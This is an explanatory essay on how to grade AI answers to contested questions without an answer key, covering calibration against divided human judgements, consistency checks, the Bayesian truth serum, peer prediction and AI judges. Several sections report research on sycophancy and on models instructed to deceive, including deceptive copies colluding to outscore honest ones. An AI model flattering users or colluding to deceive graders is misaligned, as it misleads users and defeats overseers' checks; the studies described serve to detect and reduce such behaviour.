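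By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on these questions, and that both had underestimated progress in AI. The short-term results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's long-term forecasts.

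Two AI models could likewise be well calibrated on every question that has resolved, while one puts the jobs claim at 70% and the other at 30%. Their records would then give no reason to believe one over the other. A record can still rule out a bad model. If only 45% of the wage claims that a model puts at 70% turn out to be true, there is little reason to trust its answers to wage questions that haven't resolved.

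Developers could test the hope more directly than they have so far by training a model only on questions that resolve within a month, then checking its calibration on disputed questions that took five years to settle. If calibration got steadily worse as questions took longer to settle, they would have reason to expect it to be worse still on the jobs claim. If it didn't get worse, the case for trusting the model's 70% would be stronger, though it would still depend on the jobs claim being like the disputes that were settled.

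## Uncertainty where no answer will arrive

If a user asks a model whether a $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment in many states and it answers "60%", she will probably read this as the model's credence in the claim. But 60% could also be the share of economists who accept the claim, and in either case she can't tell how far the next good study would shift the number. Unlike forecasts, most contested questions never get an outcome to check a credence against. Researchers therefore often grade models against how people's judgements divide, because they can observe that.

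### Credence, share and resilience

In the 2021 poll of economists, 45% of the panel (76% of those who took a side) agreed with the claim about a $15 minimum wage. If each panellist has a 60% chance of being right, this could support a credence anywhere from 60% to about 99.5%, depending on how independently they formed their opinions.

The share of experts who agree with a claim can also be higher than any expert's confidence in it. If 40 economists each thought the claim 60% likely and had to answer yes or no, all 40 would say yes. The Clark Center reduces this problem by letting its panellists answer "uncertain" and asking them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

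Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence would barely change it. Suppose two economists each have a credence of 60% that a policy costs jobs, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A new study then reports job losses. One economist thinks this result was four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so her odds rise to 6 to 1 and her credence to 86%. The other thinks the study's method would find losses almost regardless of what happened, so he multiplies his odds by only 1.1 and ends up at 62%. A senator deciding whether to wait for the study before voting would want to know which economist is right about the method, and their shared starting credence of 60% doesn't show that.

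AI researchers sometimes treat these numbers as if they were the same. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that one earlier test compared the probabilities a model gave to answers, such as the names of countries, with how often each answer appears in a body of text. That test checks whether the model knows which answers are common, not how probable an event is. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes one measure for all labels that are themselves probabilities, including both a radiologist's 70% confidence that a scan shows cancer and the fraction of annotators (people who label examples for researchers) who chose a label. But if seven of ten radiologists see cancer in a scan, each of the ten may be certain of their own answer, and a biopsy can show that the seven were wrong.

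### Scoring against the whole split

When annotators disagree, researchers usually treat the majority's label as the reference answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that calibration error is then no longer a meaningful measure. They imagine a model that predicts exactly how people divide on every item. Its most probable label always matches the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%. But on an item where 60% of people chose that label, its confidence is only 60%, so it is badly underconfident as measured by expected calibration error. To get a perfect score, the model would have to assign 100% confidence to the majority's label even on items that divide people.

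They tested this on sentence pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed about. A hundred people had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The imagined model had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a real but much less informed model. A standard correction then cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, although its probabilities were hardly any closer to the human split.

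Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the full split of people's answers on each item. To compute DistCE, their strictest measure, they take the gap between the model's probability for each label and the share of people who chose it, then add up the gaps and halve the total.

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, give an example that is easy to work through. Five annotators rate how severe a bullying comment is, and three choose "moderate" while two choose "severe". Suppose one model gives "moderate" a probability of 60% and another gives it 95%, with the rest on "severe". Lower scores are better:

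| Measure | Model at 60% | Model at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score against the majority label | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| DistCE | 0 | 0.35 |
| Average Brier score over the five ratings | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The more confident model scores much better if "moderate" is the reference answer, but worse on the other two measures. No model can score below 0.24 in the last row, because no single probability fits both the three and the two.

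The choice of target also matters when developers correct a model's probabilities after training. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset in which annotators agree about two groups of examples and divide 70 to 30 on a third. A standard correction fitted to majority labels cut the expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but the ECE against randomly drawn annotator labels rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. On real sentence pairs with 100 annotators each, a larger version of RoBERTa had an ECE of 10.55% against individual labels when corrected with majority labels, and 2.57% when corrected with the full split of annotators' labels. Across four datasets, correcting with the full split reduced this error by 55% to 87%, though two of the four were medical datasets with simulated annotators.

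This needn't take many labels per item. In one test on photographs, a simple correction fitted to one randomly chosen annotator's label per image worked about as well as one fitted to the full split of roughly 51 labels for each.

Tao and colleagues use "true label" to mean a label drawn at random from the annotators' labels. This is a poor name in medicine. If 70% of dermatologists think a mole is harmless and 30% think it is a melanoma, a biopsy may show that the 30% were right.

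### Whether models can tell when people disagree

Models might already state lower confidence on items that divide people. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) had three small models judge whether students' explanations of mathematics problems met set criteria. Three experts also made each of the 2,100 judgements, and all three agreed on 90% of them. The table gives the models' average confidence in their own judgements.

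| Model | Experts unanimous | Experts split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.824 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 |

All three were only slightly less confident when the experts split. On a split decision, one expert in three rejects the majority's verdict.

The signal is weaker on more subjective tasks. All five annotators agreed on only 4.1% of the 9,553 bullying comments that Bisharat and colleagues studied. Their model's uncertainty scored 0.54 at picking out the contested comments, where 0.50 is chance. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) checked the stated confidence of 19 language models against a single reference label for each item. Across 15 social science tasks, the median expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.066 for the best model to 0.333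 for the worst. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options and gives each a probability. On a task about empathy in support conversations, Jev was at least 90% confident on 78% of items but matched the reference label on only 38% of those.

Other results are more encouraging. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that annotators of one dataset agreed more on items where two leading models concentrated their probability on one label, though the pattern was weaker for a third model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that models disagree much more about texts that people disagree about. Disagreement among several models may therefore be a better warning of human disagreement than any single model's confidence.

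Developers can also train a model to report how annotators split. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) rewarded models partly for stating a confidence close to the share of annotators who chose the label. On a sarcasm recognition test, the average gap between an 8-billion-parameter model's probabilities and the annotators' split was 0.42 before training. The gap fell to 0.22 after training on majority labels and to 0.15 with their method, with similar accuracy (84% and 86%). Higher accuracy doesn't always come with a smaller gap, since showing the untrained model two worked examples raised its accuracy from 49% to 56% but widened the gap to 0.45.

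### Measuring popularity

A model that does well on these measures is good at predicting people's responses. A moderator needs roughly this ability to judge how readers will react to a comment, and so does a model answering a user who asks what economists think about minimum wages.

Scoring a model against individual opinions is a poor test of the jobs claim. Suppose the wage increase did eliminate 500 jobs, and three of five economists believe this. A model that uses payroll records to work this out and gives the claim a 95% probability gets an average Brier score of 0.36 against the five economists' opinions. A model that only counts those opinions and gives the claim 60% gets a better score, 0.24. The scores are the same as for the bullying comment, but here the model with the worse score has the better answer.

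The penalty is largest when a small minority is right. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused many of them, work that later won them a Nobel Prize. Suppose that 5% of specialists accepted their claim in 1984. A model that gave it a 5% probability would have had a perfect DistCE of 0, while one that gave it 90% would have scored 0.85. Based on what doctors now know, the first model's Brier score would be about 0.90 and the second's about 0.01.

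When a question divides people, a model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with them more often than they agree with each other. If the split is 60 to 40, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but the model agrees with a random person 60% of the time. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found this effect in a set of paired statements. Two human judgements of the same pair matched 75.2% of the time, while Jev matched 80.1% of the judgements and could have matched at most 87.1%. A developer could easily conclude from such a result that the model judges better than people do, when it may only be more conventional.

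*GrowLoop* raises a related objection, that a judgement can be reasonable even if none of the annotators gave it. It therefore requires a match with people only where they agree, and accepts any plausible judgement elsewhere. This protects unusual answers to questions that divide people, but specialists mostly agreed about ulcers in 1984, so a grader following this rule would have required the wrong answer.

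The split also depends on whom the researchers ask. In a dataset of ironic texts that Bisharat and colleagues examined, most men disagreed with most women on 26% of items. A model trained on the combined split predicted both groups better than one trained on majority labels, but it still predicted the men's judgements better than the women's. On minimum wages, a developer would have to choose whether to ask economists, voters or low-paid workers, and each choice could produce a different "correct" probability.

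Matching expert opinion is still a sensible default for a model with no better evidence, since experts are right more often than the people who reject their views. But a model graded on how well it matches expert opinion gets no credit for finding out that the experts are wrong.

### Whether a moral claim can have a probability

The jobs claim has an answer, so we could assign it a probability. The harm claim also depends on how to weigh the 97 workers who gained against the three who lost their jobs, and it isn't obvious that a probability can apply to that weighing.

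One reason to think uncertainty can make sense where no answer will arrive is that people are surer of some moral claims than of others. Most are more confident that slavery is wrong than that eating meat is, and arguments can change how confident they are. Their confidence also seems relevant to what they should do. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend taking it into account much as people do with factual risks. For example, someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that eating meat is seriously wrong has some reason to eat less of it.

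Moral credences can also be combined with factual ones. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that the increase caused the three workers to lose their jobs, and a 40% probability that such losses would outweigh the others' gains. If the harm claim requires both, and the two are independent, its probability is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. Perfect employment records could lower this to zero or raise it to 40%, but no higher, because the remaining doubt is about values. A user who sees both probabilities can tell how much she would gain from more research.

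But if moral claims are neither true nor false, it is unclear what the 40% is a probability of. Expressivists hold that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval or a desire that people not do it, rather than describing a fact. In 2002 the philosopher Michael Smith argued that this view can't account for moral uncertainty. Moral judgements vary in how confident a person is, how important she thinks the matter is, and how stable her confidence is as she learns more. Desires vary only in strength and stability. A desire's stability can correspond to the stability of her confidence, but its strength would then have to represent both confidence and importance, which can differ widely. For example, someone may be certain that a white lie is slightly wrong, and unsure whether abortion is wrong but convinced that it is very wrong if it is.

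James Lenman and Michael Ridge replied that a moral judgement combines an attitude with an ordinary belief. On one version, a person endorses whatever an ideal adviser would recommend and is 40% confident that the adviser would oppose the wage increase. The 40% is an ordinary probability about what the adviser would say. Bykvist and Jonas Olson argued in 2009 that replies of this kind fail. One difficulty is that a person can also doubt whether she has the right ideal of an adviser, and the 40% doesn't cover that doubt.

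Andrew Sepielli suggested in 2012 that the attitude has two strengths. How strongly a person favours blaming someone represents her confidence, and how much blame she favours represents importance. This gives expressivists the third dimension that Smith said they lacked. They still have to explain why the strengths should behave like probabilities. Credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, but it is less clear why the strengths of two attitudes should.

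A developer doesn't need to settle whether there are moral facts before letting a model express moral doubt, since people with very different theories of ethics all say they are unsure. Grading that doubt is harder. If a model gives a 40% probability that the worst-off should come first, a grader can check any arithmetic the model does with that number, but no outcome will show whether the 40% was right, even if there are moral facts. A survey finding that 40% of people put the worst-off first would only measure how common that opinion is.

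### When a hedge is informative

Most answers express uncertainty in words, which readers interpret very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35, but an official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

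The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines the terms it uses for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%. A separate scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, covers the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree about it. An AI system could also use two defined scales, one for its credence and one for the state of the evidence.

A hedge is informative if the speaker would have chosen different words given different evidence. Suppose that, on questions with known answers, a model attaches "probably" to 80% of the true claims it discusses and 40% of the false ones. A reader who thought a claim was equally likely to be true or false should raise her estimate that it is true to 67% when she sees "probably" attached to it. If the model adds "but this is debated" to 95% of true and false claims alike, those words should not change her estimate.

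Even on contested questions, where nobody can count true and false claims, a tester can check whether a model's answers change with the evidence. She could give the model a strong study that finds job losses after a minimum wage increase, then one that finds none, and compare the answers. If the model writes both times that the increase "may have reduced employment", the developer can't be caught in an error, but the user learns almost nothing. Rules that punish overconfident statements can encourage this hedging, because a claim with "may" in it is very hard to prove false.

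More specific hedges are more useful and easier to criticise. A reader who is told "The increase probably cost some jobs, but the estimate assumes that the factory would have closed anyway" knows what to investigate, and an economist can object to the assumption. "Economists disagree" gives them nothing specific to check. It was equally true in 2013, when the panel split almost evenly over a $9 minimum, and in 2021, when three times as many panellists agreed as disagreed that a $15 minimum would lower employment in many states.

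## Scoring without an answer key: consistency and peer prediction

A tester who can't find out whether a model's answers are true can still check whether they are consistent. If a model gives one user a figure of 500 jobs lost to a wage increase and gives another a figure of zero for the same increase, the tester knows without seeing payroll records that at least one answer is wrong. She can also compare the model's answers with those of other models or people. Researchers have developed both checks into scores that need no reference answer.

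### What a contradiction reveals

Suppose a tester asks a model for three probabilities in separate conversations:

- The increase eliminated at least 500 jobs: 70%.
- The increase eliminated fewer than 500 jobs: 45%.
- The increase eliminated at least 500 jobs and also cut average hours: 75%.

The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%, but 70% and 45% add up to 115%. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, so 75% is too high if one part has a probability of 70%. It is also too high if there is a 45% chance that fewer than 500 jobs disappeared, because that leaves only a 55% chance that 500 or more did. Each pair of figures conflicts, so at least two of the three have to change.

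Logic doesn't determine which two estimates should change. The model could keep the 70%, lower the 45% to 30% and lower the 75% to 60%. It could keep the 45%, lower the 70% to 55% and lower the 75% to 50%. Or it could keep the 75%, raise the 70% to 80% and lower the 45% to 20%. All three repairs are consistent, but the probability of the larger loss ranges from 55% to 80% across them.

Bets can measure how bad a contradiction is. If the model buys bets at prices equal to its probabilities, it will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if at least 500 jobs disappeared, and 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if fewer did. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.15 and pays out $1 however many jobs disappeared, for a guaranteed profit of 15 cents.

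Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use the profit a trader could guarantee in a market with logarithmic scoring. For a claim with probability *p* and a negation with probability *q*, the profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. It is 0.010 for probabilities of 50% and 60%, which is roughly where Paleka and colleagues start counting a failure, and 0.024 for 70% and 45%. A gap of the same size scores higher near certainty. For example, 89% and 1% miss 100% by ten points, as 50% and 60% do, but they score 0.057.

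### Tests on AI forecasters

Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight models. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs based on questions from forecasting platforms and 52% of those based on news articles. It failed about as often when two questions differed only in wording. Current models forecast much better and may well be more consistent.

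The more lasting finding is that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The events had already happened, so Paleka and colleagues could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. Over all the checks, the correlation was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The negation check was erratic, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. A check on conditional probabilities had the highest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71. It requires the probability of one event, multiplied by the probability of another if the first happens, to equal the probability of both. Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, and the sample of forecasters was small.

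Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's probabilities for related questions to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. A model can pass several checks by answering 50% to every question, but it would fail the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be part of why the conditional check was more informative.

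Consistency checks are attractive for contested questions because a tester doesn't have to wait for an outcome. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 3,000 checks on events that resolve by 2028, which she could use immediately. She could write similar checks for the jobs claim, but the correlation between consistency and accuracy comes from short-term forecasts and might not hold for that claim.

### Training for consistency

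In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models directly for consistency. Ordinary training grades one answer at a time, but some faults only appear when someone compares answers. Their main example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A model might tell a trade unionist that the increase caused no job losses and tell an employer that it caused many, and each answer could look reasonable to a grader who saw only that conversation.

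In their proposal, a consistency function scores a pair of related answers 0 if they fit together and −1 if they don't. Developers would add the average of these scores, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual training objective. They could target different faults by changing the rule for which answers should match.

One objection is that somebody still has to write that rule. Pres and colleagues reply that recognising a contradiction is easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can do much of the checking. This is plausible for the number of jobs lost, but less so for the harm claim, since a model can correctly give different answers to users who mean different things by "hurt".

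Pres and colleagues also warn that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to commit to an answer, so they want to combine consistency training with rewards for helpful, specific answers. They don't claim that models should be perfectly consistent, and they cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

Such training could stop a model from changing its job figures to please the user. But a model that told everyone the increase eliminated no jobs would get full marks for consistency even if the increase had eliminated 500. Testers also compare how a model answers left-wing and right-wing versions of a prompt, but this mainly tests neutrality.

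### Tests borrowed from economics

A question about what a policy is worth may have no probability to check. Alexander and Kling propose borrowing tests from stated-preference economics, which uses surveys to estimate what people would pay for things without a market price, such as a cleaner river. Economists can't compare the answers with real payments, so they check whether the answers respond to things that should matter. For example, people should want a policy less as it gets more expensive.

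Alexander and Kling gave six AI models a published survey about water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. Each question describes an improvement and an annual tax that a household would pay for five years, then asks for a yes or no vote. Three of the models were from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5) and three were from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Terra).

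The models acted as advisers to a household of four. An adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made a mistake, whereas a person who votes inconsistently may just have odd preferences. The cases combined three levels of improvement, three regions, three household incomes and ten taxes from $20 to $3,000. Each model voted ten times on every case, for a total of 16,200 votes. Alexander and Kling defined a model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half its votes were "yes".

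| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Support falls as the tax rises | At $3,000 and an income of $75,000, support was 0% for Sonnet 5 and 8% for Terra, but 87% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Haiku 4.5 |
| An improvement is worth at least as much as a smaller one it includes | One violation, small enough to be chance |
| Cleaning up a distant watershed is worth less than cleaning up one's own | Held in all 33 comparisons |
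| The whole region is worth at least as much as the home watershed inside it | Sonnet 5 and Terra always passed; Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight comparisons |
| Willingness to pay rises with income | Never fell in 69 comparisons |

Alexander and Kling acknowledge that many comparisons passed by default because the taxes stopped at $3,000. The tests still showed a large difference between the oldest and newest models and, unlike a single accuracy score, they showed where the models failed.

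Passing these coherence tests doesn't make a model's answers correct, as Alexander and Kling warn. For a modest improvement to the local watershed, at an income of $75,000, a standard statistical model puts Sonnet 5's willingness to pay at $1,155 a year and Terra's at $1,623. The average for people in the original survey was $316. A model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, or it could have learned from economics papers what the tests expect.

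A tester could check the harm claim similarly by changing the number of workers who lose their jobs from three to 30 and keeping everything else the same. A sensible model should become more willing to say that the increase hurt the group. But a model could pass this test whether it gives the worst-off a little extra weight or a lot.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction replaces the missing answer key with other respondents. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT published a well-known version called the Bayesian truth serum, which he designed for surveys on subjective matters. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out the scoring. The main part is

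information score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares).

An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Respondents also get a prediction score, based on a proper scoring rule.

Suppose a large group of economists has to say whether a wage increase reduced employment. They all start out thinking that either 90% or 60% of the group believes it did, and that the two are equally likely. Each then treats her own belief as evidence about what the others believe. An economist who believes the increase reduced employment raises the probability of the 90% case to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and expects 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of the group to say "yes". One who doesn't believe it lowers that probability to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, and expects 66% to say "yes". Both expect most of the group to say "yes", but the second economist expects 34% to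 say "no", while the first expects 22%.

If the real division is 60 to 40, 40% say "no", while the geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is 26.2%. Each "no" therefore scores ln(0.4 ÷ 0.262) = 0.42. If the division is 90 to 10, each "no" scores −0.83. The dissenter thinks the 60% situation has an 80% chance, so by answering "no" she expects 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17. The same calculation gives the other expected scores:

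| Economist's real belief | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The increase cost jobs | 0.02 | −0.33 |
| The increase did not cost jobs | −0.12 | 0.17 |

Honesty pays for both of them, even though the dissenter expects to be in the minority.

The general proof uses Bayes' rule. Let *w* be the real division of opinion in a large group. The information score for an answer *k* then equals

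ln(P(*w* | *k*) ÷ P(*w*)) − average of ln(P(*s* | *k*) ÷ P(*s*)),

where the average is over the answers *s* that people in the group hold. Roughly, this is what holding *k* reveals about the whole group minus what it reveals about one typical member.

Suppose a respondent holds *t* but considers answering *k*. Her expected loss is the difference between what *t* and *k* imply about the whole division, minus the difference between what they imply about one person's answer. Both differences are Kullback–Leibler divergences. One person's answer is only a sample from the whole division, so it can't distinguish *t* from *k* better than the division can. The loss is therefore never negative. For the economist who thinks the increase eliminated jobs, the loss from answering "no" is 0.38 − 0.03 = 0.35, which matches the table.

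The proof assumes that the group is large, that everyone starts with the same expectations and that the others answer honestly. It does not depend on whether the increase led to job losses. Every number in the example would be the same even if the whole group had relied on a flawed survey.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same comparison to choose an answer, selecting the one that is more popular than people predicted. The usual example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people answer yes because Philadelphia is more famous.

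*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example of the rule. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say "yes" and predict that 95% will agree with them. The other 20% know the answer, but they also know the common mistake and predict that 80% will say "yes". The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% say "yes", so "no" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it, whereas a majority vote would pick the wrong answer.

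According to MIT, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote when human groups answered questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

The "surprisingly popular" rule depends on a minority that knows the answer and understands why others don't. Without one, the rule can pick a false answer. Suppose 5% of people believe a false conspiracy theory and predict that 10% do, while everyone else predicts 2%. The average prediction is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%, which is below the actual 5%, so the theory is surprisingly popular. On a disputed question, the vote shares alone don't show whether an unexpectedly large minority has better evidence, like the doctors who suspected that a bacterium caused ulcers, or has only attracted less notice than it expected.

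### Peer prediction with language models

Researchers first applied the idea to popular misconceptions. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that surprisingly likely answers were more often true on TruthfulQA, the test of common myths.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum as a training reward. They had one model answer a true-or-false question many times while the user pushed a view, and scored each answer against the rest. Training reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%, without an answer key. But the score tracks the model's beliefs, so accuracy improved because many of those beliefs were already correct.

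The proof that honesty is an equilibrium may not explain why the mechanism reduced sycophancy. Of the other mechanisms Mytsyk and colleagues tried, one that also makes honesty an equilibrium but gives no extra reward for rare answers did not reduce sycophancy, while one that gives this reward did. They therefore suspect that the extra reward causes the reduction, but they call this a conjecture because they compared only four mechanisms on one dataset.

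Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, developed a method for grading long written answers from different models. It works as follows:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. The method picks one participant as the source, whose answer it will score, and another as the target.
3. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how probable the target's answer is before seeing the source's answer.
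4. The expert reads the source's answer and estimates the probability again.
5. The source scores ln(probability after) − ln(probability before).
6. The method repeats this with every pairing and every expert, and adds up each participant's scores.

If the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 20% to 50%, the source scores ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source scores −0.69. The expert can also receive a logarithmic score for its probabilities.

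The expert doesn't have to know the right answer, and in the experiments it was often much weaker than the participants. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror can work out less alone than a clever one and so depends more on the witness, which makes it easier to see whether the witness helped or misled them.

They tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, using the answer keys only to check the results. In one experiment they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers then recovered most of the loss. The expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training with a 7-billion-parameter AI judge worked less well.

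In another experiment, the researchers told some participants to deceive and checked whether the scores could identify them. AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

This is good evidence that peer prediction can detect deception that a weak judge misses. Its relation to correctness is less stable. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right was 0.19, while with a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16. Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations tend to be low when an answer can only be right or wrong. They also compared average scores with average accuracy across subjects, and found large differences between fields:

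| Field | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Science and technology overall | 0.66 |
| Other subjects overall | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Even these questions had answer keys, so the results give little reason to expect the scores to track truth on contested questions in the humanities.

### When respondents share a mistake

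Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone begins with the same expectations, honest answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives participants higher scores. With different expectations, honesty is still approximately best if the groups of participants and experts are large and varied enough. Neither result rules out collusion. In a test with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two copies deceived. With a much smaller expert, honest copies usually still scored higher, though results were mixed when three of the four deceived.

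Models can produce the same effect without any intent to deceive. Suppose an increase eliminated 500 jobs, but most models learned from a flawed survey that it eliminated none. Before reading the source's answer, the expert gives a 50% probability that the target will answer "none". If the source answers "none, according to the survey", the expert might raise this to 90%, and the source scores 0.59. If the source answers "500, according to payroll records", the expert might lower it to 40%, so the true answer scores lower, at −0.22.

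Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can help an expert predict what less-informed targets will say, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. The source could say that payroll records show 500 lost jobs but that many people rely on a survey that found none. That answer might also raise the expert's probability to 90% and earn 0.59, in which case the better answer would only tie with the worse one.

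Current models share many mistakes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested majority votes, votes weighted by confidence and the surprisingly popular rule on five open models and four sets of questions. No method consistently beat asking one model once, even with 25 answers from each model. On questions about events that happened after the models were trained, every method did about as well as chance. When several models got a mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

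On 35 very hard expert questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The individual models were right only 10% to 28% of the time, so reversing almost any vote would have helped, and the result counts less against the rule than it seems to. But it suggests that there was no informed minority among the models whose answer the rule could have selected.

Shared knowledge can't fully explain why models agree. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs still agreed much more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35.

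Two further studies found that models can agree strongly on wrong answers. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examined repeated answers from the same model to difficult science questions and reported wrong-consensus rates of 42% to 60%. If errors were independent and the questions equally hard, the expected rate would be less than 9%. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had groups of models discuss a well-known logic puzzle. When the puzzle was disguised so that they could not solve it by remembering the usual solution, the models still agreed almost completely and were mostly wrong.

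*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that votes among independently trained models beat repeated votes from one model on reasoning problems, because the models' errors overlapped less. But for the jobs claim, separate training is not enough if every model draws on the same survey. A developer would do better to give some of the models different evidence, such as payroll records, tax data or interviews with employers. Agreement would then be harder to attribute to a shared source.

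*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* suggests also treating agreement as a warning that a question needs more checking, by looking up evidence or asking a person. For example, if all the models give the same answer but cite the same survey, a developer might send the question to a researcher.

### Whether peer prediction can score values

Prelec designed the truth serum partly for questions meant to find out the respondent's own opinion. If a survey asks people whether the wage increase hurt the 100 workers, an honest answer shows how each person weighs the 97 against the three. The serum can give people a reason to report that weighing instead of the one they expect to be popular. Similarly, a developer could reward a model for giving its own view of the harm claim, whatever the user seems to think.

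Qiu and colleagues' method would instead score an answer by how much it helps an expert predict other models' answers. An answer that puts the worst-off first helps with models that do the same, but it helps less if most models in the group judge by total pay. The score therefore depends on the values of the models the developer included, and adding more models of one kind could reverse the ranking.

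The surprisingly popular rule goes further by selecting an answer as correct. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* presents it as suitable for judgements of artistic merit and for legal and historical disputes. Suppose 30% of people say that the increase hurt the workers, but on average people predicted that 20% would say so. The rule would select the 30%'s answer as correct. If there are moral facts, the 30% might have noticed one that the others missed. But the figures would be the same if people had only underestimated how many of their neighbours put the worst-off first.

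## Grading by judges: expert rubrics, AI judges and debate

Peer prediction scores an answer by how well it predicts other answers, so nobody has to examine the reasoning behind it. A judge can examine that reasoning. If a model claims that a wage increase eliminated 500 jobs in a city, an economist can ask which study the figure comes from and whether it includes jobs lost to a factory fire. Courts and academic journals have long relied on judges for questions that have no answer key, but the lack of a key also makes it hard to find out how often the judges are right.

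### How NewsBench turns expert opinion into a score

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots answer questions about news and politics. The company Forum AI launched the test in May 2026. It has 3,135 prompts: 1,500 from Reddit and other places where people discuss politics, 750 written by experts to probe for particular weaknesses, and 885 that are synthetic. Forum AI replaces about 500 prompts a month to keep up with the news.

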